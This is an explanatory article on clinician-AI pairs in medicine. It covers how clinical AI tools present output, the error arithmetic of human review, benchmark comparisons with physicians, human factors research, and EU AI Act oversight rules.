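# The AI-human dyad in clinical settings: how clinicians and AI tools together make care safer or less safe

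## How AI tools take part in clinical decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools in medicine are computer programs that take in patient data, such as an image, blood results or a typed description, and return output a clinician can use. A clinician is anyone who makes decisions about a patient's care, including doctors, nurses and physician assistants. Most of these tools affect the patient only through a clinician. For example, a radiologist looks at the tool's mark on an X-ray before writing the report, and a family doctor reads a suggested reply before sending it. Hospitals say there is a "human in the loop" when a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. An AI-human dyad is the clinician and the tool considered together as one unit that reaches a decision about a patient.

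### What the clinician receives

Health AI also includes phone apps for patients and scheduling software for hospitals. The useful way to sort the tools that clinicians use is by what each tool shows them, because that determines what they can check.

Imaging tools give clinicians a mark or a score. Developers train a program on a large stock of images that experts have labelled, and the program then computes a number for each new image, roughly how strongly it resembles the ones with disease. If the number is above a threshold, the screen shows a box or a coloured patch; otherwise it shows nothing. Angus, Khera and colleagues give two examples in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the October 2025 report of a meeting that the medical journal JAMA convened. One is software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and the other is software inside a portable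 heart ultrasound machine that produces a diagnosis on the spot.

Software in the electronic health record recalculates a patient's risk as new pulse readings, temperatures and laboratory results arrive, and sends a risk alert when the risk crosses a threshold. The usual example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a delay of hours matters. The alert arrives unrequested, and the nurse who gets it may be busy with another patient. Angus and colleagues mention one sepsis alert system that spread without prior peer-reviewed evaluation and had high rates of both missed cases and false alarms.

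Some AI tools write full drafts for the clinician to edit and sign. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a visit note, often with billing codes and sometimes with possible diagnoses. Other products draft replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website. The clinician can catch a wrong sentence by reading the draft, but has to remember the conversation to notice that the scribe left out a symptom the patient mentioned.

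Clinicians can also type questions to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. Some clinicians use the same general chatbots as the public. Others use medical products that first search journal articles and guidelines and then base the answer on the results, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenEvidence is the best-known of these products in the United States. Clinicians influence the output more here than with an image tool, because a detail they leave out of the question cannot shape the answer.

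In the last kind, the tool checks the clinician's work in the background. The clinician examines the patient and enters a diagnosis and a plan, and software compares the plan with the record and with guidelines. The software gives a warning only if something looks wrong, such as a drug that the patient is allergic to or a test that the symptoms call for but nobody has ordered. The clinician therefore forms a judgement before the tool produces any output, whereas a draft usually comes before the clinician's judgement.

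Real products mix these. A scribe that also proposes a treatment is part draft and part advice.

### One X-ray, from request to result

Suppose a 64-year-old former smoker has had a cough for six weeks, and her family doctor orders a chest X-ray. The hospital runs every chest X-ray through an AI tool that checks for signs of lung cancer.

People influence the tool's output before it analyses her image. Months earlier, someone at the hospital or the manufacturer chose the score threshold for drawing a box, and a lower threshold means more boxes on more images. The radiographer can also affect the result, because a blurred or badly angled image can change the score.

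The software gives the patient's image a score of 0.71, above the threshold of 0.50, and draws a box around a faint shadow near the top of the right lung. If the hospital lets the tool reorder the queue, it also affects the radiologist's work before he sees the image, by moving it up his list so that he reads it at nine in the morning instead of four in the afternoon.

How the box affects the clinician depends partly on when the software shows it. If it is there when the image opens, he will probably look there first. If the software hides it until he has recorded his own impression, he can compare the two. Say he takes the shadow for a rib crossing a blood vessel. When the box appears, he looks again and opens an X-ray from two years ago, which the tool does not use. It shows no shadow there, so he now thinks the box is right. He might have dismissed the box if the old X-ray had looked different,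 and he might not have opened that X-ray if forty more images were waiting.

The parts of the image without a box also affect the clinician reading it. The tool scored a second shadow, half hidden behind the heart, below its threshold, so it drew no box there. Without his noticing, the missing box can reassure him enough to stop searching when he would otherwise have continued.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this kind of work as a change in the clinician's role "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". The clinician accepts, rejects or revises what the AI has already produced. The radiologist's report recommends a CT scan, a more detailed three-dimensional X-ray. The family doctor who reads the report may not know that the AI showed the radiologist a box, though the box is part of the reason her patient is going for a scan.

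Some weeks later the scan, and perhaps a biopsy (a tissue sample that a pathologist examines), will show whether the shadow was cancer. If the radiologist learns the result, it will change how much weight he gives the next box. If the people who maintain the tool learn it, they may move the threshold or retrain the program. If none of them learn it, the radiologist and the tool will treat the next image as they treated this one.

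### Counting right and wrong

Checking whether an AI tool's output was right requires a correct answer to compare it with, which researchers call the ground truth. For a suspected cancer, this might be a biopsy result or a couple of years of follow-up in which no cancer appeared. No such test can answer a question like "what should this patient's doctor do next?", so a panel of experts has to decide. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used this approach to build a safety test for medical AI in the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*. Three board-certified physicians independently rated each possible action in a case on a nine-point scale. For 95.5% of the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, their three scores fell within a three-point range. That is good agreement, but the ground truth in such a test can be no better than the panel's judgment.

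Once the ground truth is known, a tool's performance can be measured by counting its right and wrong answers. The table shows results for a hypothetical tool on 1,000 chest X-rays, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shows a mark | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Tool shows no mark | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the tool marks, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unmarked, here 891 of 990, also 90%. The tool marks the other 99 healthy patients, and these marks are false alarms.

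When 1% of patients have cancer, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will mark 108 of 1,000 X-rays, but only 9 of those marks will be cancers. A radiologist using the tool will therefore spend most of their time with it correctly dismissing marks. Most marks are wrong because the prevalence is low. In a lung clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, the same tool would produce 90 true marks and 90 false ones per 1,000 X-rays, so half its marks would be right.

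Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor guide when a disease is rare. This tool gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, but a tool that never marked anything would get 990 right while missing every cancer.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch the tenth cancer but add another hundred false alarms. The same kind of table can also describe the radiologist working alone, or the reports he signs after seeing the tool's marks, and the three tables may differ.

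### Harmful acts and missing ones

A treatment plan can fail in two ways. It can include something harmful, which is an error of commission, or leave out something needed, which is an error of omission. Wu and colleagues illustrate both with a simple urinary tract infection. A good plan includes a urine test, a standard first-choice antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Adding an opioid for the pain or sending the patient to the emergency room would be an error of commission, and leaving out the antibiotic would be an error of omission.

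Experts rate each action on a nine-point scale. A score of 7 or higher means the plan should contain the action, and leaving it out counts as an omission. A score of 3 or lower means the plan should not contain it, and recommending it counts as a commission. Omitting or recommending an action with a score in between counts as neither. The further a score is from the midpoint, the worse the possible harm, with 1 and 9 marking the severe cases.

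Precision is the share of a tool's recommendations that are appropriate, so every error of commission lowers it. In the X-ray table, precision is one in twelve. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of needed actions that the tool recommends, and it falls with every error of omission.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools on cases adapted from real written consultations between family doctors and specialists at Stanford. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could do severe harm if a doctor followed the advice unchanged. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, they also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It could do harm only by omission, but it still had the potential to do severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

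The four-fifths figure for omissions is probably somewhat high. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being prompted. Still, a large share of the omissions would have to be discounted for these reasons before they became a minority.

### How widely clinicians use the tools in 2026

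The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 72% had built at least one use of AI into their work, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

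Most of that use involved reading and writing. The most common use was summarizing research and care standards, reported by 39%, up from 13% two years earlier. Thirty percent used AI for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, 28% for visit notes and billing codes, 28% for chart summaries, and 19% for draft replies to patients. Only 17% reported using AI to assist with diagnosis.

By November, more than half of the US physicians in another survey said they used AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors and offers its own AI tools, conducted the survey and found that use was spreading from administrative work to clinical questions.

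Usage logs, unlike surveys, don't depend on who answers and what they remember. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) summarises a study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent 270 million queries over that period. About 52% of the queries were about clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and another 14% were about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a wrong answer.

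Imaging tools are also widespread, but hospitals buy them, and individual doctors may hardly think of them as AI. Angus and colleagues estimated that 90% of US health systems had some imaging AI. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,200 clinical AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging.

### How strong the models are alone

On written cases, the best models now outscore physicians, often by a wide margin. One example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, whose results *Science* published in October 2026. Most medical AI gets all the facts of a case at once, but MAI-DxO has to choose what to ask and which tests to order, as a doctor would, and revise its list of diagnoses as results come in. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study from 凤凰网, one language model plays five doctors in turn. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most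 likely diseases, another picks the tests, and a third only argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check the work.

In one case, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 without the five roles ordered several tests for nerve disease and never reached the diagnosis. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C level and diagnosed scurvy.

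Microsoft's AI system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36% for physicians who could look things up. The journal published these cases because they were unusual, and the physicians were generalists, so the gap in an ordinary clinic could be quite different. But the system also did better than physicians on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions, and its work-ups cost less, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

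AI's lead over physicians is smaller in everyday medicine and depends on the model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared AI and physicians on about 150 primary care cases, with scores out of 100. Claude Opus scored 90.3 for the choice of tests and 86.6 for first treatment, while physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. Gemini scored 72.1 and 62.9, not far above the physicians. Scores vary similarly on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of clinical tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists 59.0 for the clinicians' version of ChatGPT, 48.1 for the same underlying model without the clinical product, and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. Grok 4.2 scored 36.1, below the physicians.

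It is still disputed whether medical AI products outperform general chatbots. Wu and colleagues found that the retrieval-based clinical tools made fewer harmful errors than the leading general models. But Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* discusses a contested study in which general models outperformed OpenEvidence on benchmarks. Clinicians regularly use both, and Spichak notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either improves patient outcomes.

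## The clinician and the tool as one unit of analysis

Benchmarks compare models with physicians when each answers alone, but patients usually receive the decision of a clinician and an AI tool working together. This dyad can have an error rate that nobody would have predicted from the model's score or the clinician's.

### Members, inputs, output and boundary

The dyad consists of one clinician and one AI tool. "Tool" here means the program as the hospital has installed it, including its threshold and display, because that is what the clinician works with.

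The inputs are all the information about the patient that the clinician or the tool uses, and the two seldom use the same information. The radiologist in the earlier example opened an old X-ray that the tool did not receive. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) note in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* that a doctor can judge from the end of the bed how ill a patient looks, while an algorithm that reads electronic records cannot. Sometimes one controls the other's input, as when a clinician types a question to a chatbot.

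The unit's output is the final decision, such as a signed report, an order for a scan or a choice to do nothing. The tool's mark and the clinician's first impression are steps inside the unit, and researchers can record them separately if they fix the order. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's output, then gave a final decision. In one study, 21 medical professionals classified heartbeat patterns in 20 heart tracings with a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions with a real one. In everyday practice, the unaided diagnosis is often not recorded because the tool's mark is already on the screen when the image opens. The clinician and the tool still form a unit, but it is harder to tell what each contributed.

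The unit of analysis includes what the clinician and the tool do until the clinician commits to a decision. It excludes the patient and the manager who sets the number of images per shift. Both can affect the decision, but they count as part of the conditions under which the dyad works. Someone studying a different problem could reasonably draw the boundary elsewhere. Baxter writes in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), a handbook entry on the field that first studied such pairs, that the boundary depends on the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis.

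### Why the joint result needs its own measurement

A unit of analysis is the thing a study makes its claims about. If the dyad is the unit, a claim about safety is a claim about final decisions, and nobody can work it out from the tool's accuracy and the clinician's accuracy. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 X-rays and a radiologist working alone is right on 80. Their answers might overlap like this:

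| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 75 | 15 |
| Tool wrong | 5 | 5 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 X-rays, a radiologist alone gets 80 right and an AI tool alone gets 90 right. They disagree on 20, and the radiologist keeps his answer whenever the tool agrees with it. The dyad gets 95 right if he settles every disagreement correctly and 75 if he settles every one wrongly. If he always ignores the tool, the dyad gets 80 right, and if he always follows it, 90. The range also depends on how often both are wrong on the same X-ray. If that never happened, the same standalone scores would allow a range from 70 to 100.

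Even this arithmetic is too simple, since it treats the radiologist's own judgement as fixed, and a missing box can cut his search short.

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a Danish study in which an AI system recognised cardiac arrest from emergency calls better than the operators did, yet operators who had the AI's support did not improve significantly. The study measured accuracy and speed and did not investigate the reason. Perhaps the system raised so many false alarms that operators lost confidence in it, or perhaps they were already so good that little room for improvement remained. Testing the AI and the operators only separately would have led evaluators to expect a gain, which supports evaluating algorithms and their users together, as Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* recommends.

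### Control rooms and cockpits

The idea of studying a person and a tool as one unit is older than medical AI. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of that research began in industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined plants where computers had taken over most of the control. Designers who thought human operators were unreliable automated whatever they could, leaving the operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that included monitoring the computer. But the computer had been installed because it did the job better than the operators, so it was unclear by what standard they should accept or reject its decisions. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. She also cited an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and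 checking the computer added to their workload. Testing the computer and the operators separately would not have revealed that problem.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods called the combination of human and machine a joint cognitive system. They defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods applied the idea to an imaginary computer consultant that closely resembles a present-day diagnostic tool. The user supplies the data, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Developers at the time judged such programs by whether their solutions were usually correct. Woods proposed defining the system as the human plus the machine, and calling it effective only if it maximised their joint performance.

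He had some modelling to support this. In models where an automated detector decides first and a person second, the pair could do better or worse than the detector alone, depending mainly on the detector's threshold and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. Even a sensitive detector quickly lost its value as evidence if it leaned towards one answer.

Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, added that operators work from a mental model of the machine, and that the machine's design reflects assumptions about the operator. A sepsis alert designed for nurses who have a free minute to read it will work badly on wards where they often don't.

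Cognitive scientists reached a similar position with the theory of distributed cognition. Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, treated the whole cockpit of an airliner as the unit of analysis. As the aircraft slows to land, the crew must extend parts of the wing at particular speeds, which vary with the aircraft's weight. The pilots turn a booklet to the card for the right weight, slide small markers around the airspeed dial to match it, and check each other's dials, so they need not remember the speeds themselves. Hutchins argued that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and that an observer can follow much of the process without knowing what goes on inside either pilot's mind. Hollan and Hutchins later defined such a process as including all the parts that work together in it, wherever they are.

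Woods's tradition fits clinical AI more closely than the other does. A diagnostic tool produces a new judgement about the patient, which may differ from the clinician's, whereas a speed card stores numbers that somebody has already worked out. Disagreement between the members is central to the dyad but nearly absent from the cockpit example.

### The idea in medicine

*Reimagining Healthcare Teams* (James, Singh and colleagues, 2023), published by the US agency AHRQ, is an early and fairly full medical version of this idea. It begins with Ms. Hopkins, a 72-year-old whose smart watch warned her three times in a month of an abnormal heart rhythm. She had no symptoms, did not trust the watch and did not call her doctor. At her yearly check-up, her heart tracing is normal, but Ms. Hopkins asks whether she needs more tests because her sister has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises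 the risk of stroke.

The brief separates three dyads in this story: patient and clinician, patient and AI, and clinician and AI. It then joins them into a patient-clinician-AI triad, on the grounds that each pair has gaps the third party may fill. For example, a watch may tell every wearer with a suspicious rhythm to talk to a healthcare provider, but the clinician knows the patient's age, sex and other risk factors. Those details matter because, as AHRQ notes, atrial fibrillation carries a yearly stroke risk of 0.2% for a young man with no other risk factors and more than 10% for an older woman with all of them.

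Habli and colleagues at the University of York, who approach the subject from safety engineering, argue that software is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it in a clinical setting. They would therefore ask how a human-AI team can make decisions safely, rather than how to add a human who makes the AI's decisions safe. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* illustrates the change with an infusion pump that adjusts a patient's insulin by itself. The nurse's work changes to recognising when the pump is behaving inappropriately and taking over when it can no longer control the patient's blood sugar.

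AHRQ presents AI as a team member capable of "understanding, interpreting, reasoning, relating". Habli and colleagues, however, worry that discussing what an AI "thinks" encourages people to overestimate it and to use it for jobs it has no approval for. Clinician and tool can be treated as one unit without settling this disagreement, because in Baxter's account a person using any artefact forms a joint cognitive system, whether or not the tool understands medicine.

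Several 2026 papers apply the idea to patient safety. *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) takes Macrae's argument that AI and health professionals should be treated together as a distributed cognitive system and applies it to the reconstruction of incidents. *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention* (Angioni and Di Bello, 2026) proposes the coupled human-AI system as an object of patient safety in its own right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses both "joint clinician-AI system" and "dyad". The papers name the combined system differently and draw its boundaries differently, but all of them reject evaluating the model's output alone.

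Angioni and Di Bello make the strongest claim, that a correct output can still be unsafe. They describe a patient with unusual chest pain, whose doctor at first considers reflux, anxiety and a heart problem. A fluent AI answer concentrates on reflux and anxiety, the doctor stops considering the heart, and nobody does an ECG in time. The story is plausible, but the AI's answer was incomplete, so it doesn't quite establish the claim. A better example would be a tool built only to find lung nodules that correctly marks one, after which the radiologist, satisfied with that finding, misses a broken rib. The paper is a position paper and has no data on how often either situation occurs.

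Greengrass raises a harder problem for any definition based only on the final decision. Two doctors may reach the same correct diagnosis with the same tool, one by thinking the case through and the other by accepting the tool's answer. They would get the same score, though the second may do worse when the tool is down. If that difference is real, it will show up in later decisions, so the definition still works as long as someone keeps measuring over time, and sometimes without the tool.

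### The tool, the user and the organisation

Safety work in hospitals has mostly used other units of analysis. One consultation from *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) is enough to compare them. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Suppose the endocrinologist defers to the tool and orders a biopsy, and the lump turns out to be harmless.

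An evaluation of the tool alone records one false alarm whether the specialist acts on the flag or dismisses it and sends the patient home. *From model failure to system harm* points out that a clinician may correct a false positive without harm, or it may lead to scans, biopsy, treatment and anxiety. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* likewise finds that safety assurance methods that concentrate on the AI function do not fully cover its interaction with clinicians.

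A review of the clinician alone would find that a specialist ordered an unnecessary biopsy, and would probably recommend training. It would miss that he had the right answer before the tool gave him a wrong one. Hospitals' reporting systems encourage this kind of review because, as an interviewee in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* observes, their designers assumed that humans alone made the decisions.

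Analysing the whole organisation shows other causes. To override the flag, the specialist would have had to document his reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and he would have been open to blame if the tool had been right. Clinic policy and appointment length affect how heavy that burden is. This level of analysis can miss the single exchange between specialist and tool, because a clinic's yearly biopsy rate does not distinguish a specialist who changed his mind from one who was wrong all along.

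In an analysis of the dyad, the record is that the specialist's first judgement was right, the AI output was wrong, and the final decision was wrong. The question is why the specialist changed their mind, and the answer may lie as much in how the tool displayed the suspected finding as in the specialist.

### Hard cases

Some arrangements, such as a checker that runs in the background, do not obviously contain one clinician and one tool. According to iAfrica, one such system monitored consultations in 15 Nairobi clinics and showed green when it found no problem, yellow for a warning and red for a critical one. A green light is clearly an output. In software that shows only warnings, the absence of a warning is also an output if the clinician knows the checker is running, because she can take it as approval. Greengrass warns against this inference because a missing alert is no evidence that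 a disease is absent. An evaluation of the dyad therefore has to score the cases without alerts as well as those with them. A clinician who does not know about the checker is deciding alone until the first warning appears.

When two clinicians and one tool are involved, it helps to count the decisions before counting the people. The radiologist who writes a report and the family doctor who acts on it make separate decisions, and only the radiologist saw the tool's box. The radiologist and the tool therefore form a dyad, and their report is one input to the family doctor's decision. If two radiologists look at the same box and agree on one report, the unit has three members. Splitting it into two dyads would make the radiologists' opinions seem more independent than they are, since one missing box can mislead both. Greengrass largely sets team reasoning aside because it changes the unit in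 this way.

A patient may also arrive with a chatbot's answer. By Hollan and Hutchins's rule, the chatbot is part of the unit even if the patient used it at home, because its answer now contributes to the doctor's decision. But the doctor didn't choose the tool and may not know what the patient typed. The patient decided what to ask and which parts of the reply to pass on. Ms. Hopkins, for example, kept three warnings to herself for weeks. A clinician-AI dyad leaves out the patient's choices, so the triad of patient, clinician and AI is the better unit here.

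Finally, one AI may review another. If no clinician takes part, there is no dyad, and the two programs count as a single tool with its own standalone performance. They also count as a single tool if a clinician sees only their combined answer, as when she reads a diagnosis from MAI-DxO, which uses five simulated doctors. If she sees both outputs and notices that they conflict, she can use or misjudge that conflict, so the unit is one clinician with two tools.

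### Whether two members are enough

Many researchers would say that the dyad leaves out most of what makes care safe. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, places the individual clinician below two other levels, the organisation and its governance, and recommends a framework that also covers tasks, patients and the clinical environment. *Work with technology some fundamental issues* makes the same point about industrial control rooms, where an analysis often has to include management, training and safety policies. In medicine, *From model failure to system harm* describes how a technically correct recommendation can do harm if the tool's threshold produces more referrals than the hospital can handle.

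*State of science evolving perspectives on human error* takes a more radical view. It holds that a system becomes complex once it includes people, and that complex systems are indivisible, so the unit of analysis must be the whole system. Taken strictly, this counts against studying the dyad as much as studying the lone user, because a clinician and a tool are only part of a hospital. It would also make most research impossible, because nobody can run an experiment on a health service that cannot be divided into parts.

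The dyad is the smallest unit in which errors of interaction appear. For example, a specialist may abandon a correct judgement because of the tool's wrong flag, an error that cannot occur when either is tested alone. Larger units include such errors but mix them with everything else that happens in a hospital. Researchers can still account for staffing and workload by varying them, for instance by testing the same radiologist and tool with five images waiting and with forty. In Woods's models, the person's workload was one of the main factors in how well the pair performed.

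This reply works for errors that arise while the two are reaching a decision, but not for harm that comes afterwards. Habli and colleagues, discussing software that detects deteriorating patients, note that simpler systems already in hospitals identify many of them, but that identification does not always lead to more treatment. A dyad on such a ward could make the right decision every time without making patients safer, because the delay is in acting on it. Finding that fault requires analysing the larger unit. A good result for a dyad therefore shows that it makes good decisions under the workload and staffing in which it was measured.

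## The argument that a human check makes an AI tool safe

Many people accept that clinical AI makes mistakes but still consider it safe, because a clinician reviews its output before anything happens to the patient. They expect the clinician to notice and correct the tool's errors. This is a claim about joint performance, meaning how well the dyad's final decisions turn out, but people often make it without having measured the performance of any dyad.

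Health authorities rely on the argument too. Toro-Tobon writes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. AHRQ calls the clinician in this role "the final filter". The arrangement comes from engineering, and it is attractive because it lets health services introduce AI quickly while still appearing to keep patients safe.

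### What the argument assumes

For the check to work as promised, six things have to be true:

1. The AI is sometimes wrong.
2. The reviewer can see that an output is wrong, from the screen or from what they already know.
3. The reviewer is paying attention when the wrong output appears.
4. The reviewer has the time to examine it and the authority to reject it.
5. The reviewer still has the skill to judge the case without the AI.
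6. The reviewer's judgement is independent of the AI's, so a wrong output doesn't pull the reviewer towards the same mistake.

Nobody disputes that the AI is sometimes wrong. The other five are conditions for catching an error, and all of them must hold when the error appears. Suppose each holds for 90% of the AI's errors, which seems reasonable for a good reviewer in a good hospital. If the failures are unrelated, all five hold for only 59% of errors (0.9 to the fifth power), and the reviewer misses the other 41%. In practice the failures probably overlap, since a rushed radiologist is also likely to be inattentive, so the share caught would be somewhere between 59% and 90%.

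### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose an AI tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and a clinician reviews every output. The missed-error rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that end in a wrong final decision. If the rate is 20%, 10 of the 50 errors end in a wrong decision. But a wrong output can also mislead the reviewer, and if that raises the rate to 60%, the number rises to 30.

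The reviewer also sees the 950 correct outputs and will sometimes disagree with those. If he overturns 4% of them, he adds 38 errors that the AI did not make.

| | AI alone | Reviewer misses 20% | Reviewer misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Wrong final decisions | 50 | 48 | 68 |

A reviewer who catches four out of five AI errors improves the total by only two cases. The misled reviewer catches 20 of the AI's errors but still worsens the total by 18 cases. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so wrongly overturning a small share of the correct outputs can cancel the benefit of catching most of the errors.

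The same calculation works for any tool. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *m* the share of those errors that the reviewer misses and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The final error rate is *em* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and the check reduces errors only if *f* is below *e*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *e*). With 50 errors per 1,000 cases, that limit is 4.2% for the reviewer who misses 20% of them and 2.1% for the one who misses 60%.

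If the manufacturer improves the tool until it makes only 10 errors per 1,000, the better reviewer's limit drops to 0.8%. If he still overturns 4% of correct outputs, he now adds about 40 errors while removing eight. Improving a tool can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if the clinician's behaviour stays the same.

This arithmetic overstates the reviewer's benefit in one way, because it counts every rejected wrong output as a right answer. That is correct when there are only two possible answers, such as biopsy or no biopsy, but a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis can easily settle on another. The arithmetic also counts all errors as equally harmful, which may understate the reviewer's benefit.

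### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes most AI medical devices. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, usually the companies that make the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which means accepting automated output, including its errors, too readily.

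Article 14 addresses some of the argument's premises. Its duties on understanding and interpretation should help a reviewer see errors, and the power to reverse an output is a form of authority. It does not specify how much time the reviewer gets or require that their skill be maintained. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no such rule applies to medical AI.

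The AI Act's duty on automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still have forty images waiting and see the AI tool's box on the screen before looking at the lung.

It is also unclear how to show that a system complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. For the X-ray tool, a checklist might confirm that the radiologist has a button for rejecting the box and has received a leaflet on automation bias. An experiment would show radiologists known errors and count how many they reject, and a tool that passed the checklist could easily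 fail this test.

None of this binds the makers of medical AI yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the high-risk rules were in force by 29 July 2026. For uses listed individually in the Act's Annex III, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, they start on 2 August 2028, one year later than before, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI medical devices fall in this second group because an outside body must assess them before they go on sale.

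The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Article 14 may never fully apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework for devices and limiting how far the AI Act applies to them. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform of device law on 3 December 2026. In response, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. Testing organisations have an interest in how much testing the law requires, but the warning about exemptions doesn't depend on that interest.

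### Errors the reviewer can't see

When an AI tool draws a box on an X-ray, the radiologist can check it fairly easily by looking at the place it marks. A diagnosis written in fluent prose is harder to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that checking one takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from the beginning. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI assistance has improved results in image tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The trials in the review did not test this explanation, so it is still a hypothesis.

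Other errors leave nothing on the screen to check. Hundreds of US hospitals used one sepsis alert system, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. No one had recognised how badly it performed in routine use, because clinicians encounter alerts one patient at a time. A nurse might well notice that most alerts on her ward are false, but she is much less likely to notice the missed cases, because they produce no alert for her to review.

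Sánchez also describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. In a simulated version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Even a careful doctor checking patients one at a time would have seen plausible scores, because the fault only appeared when someone compared thousands of patients.

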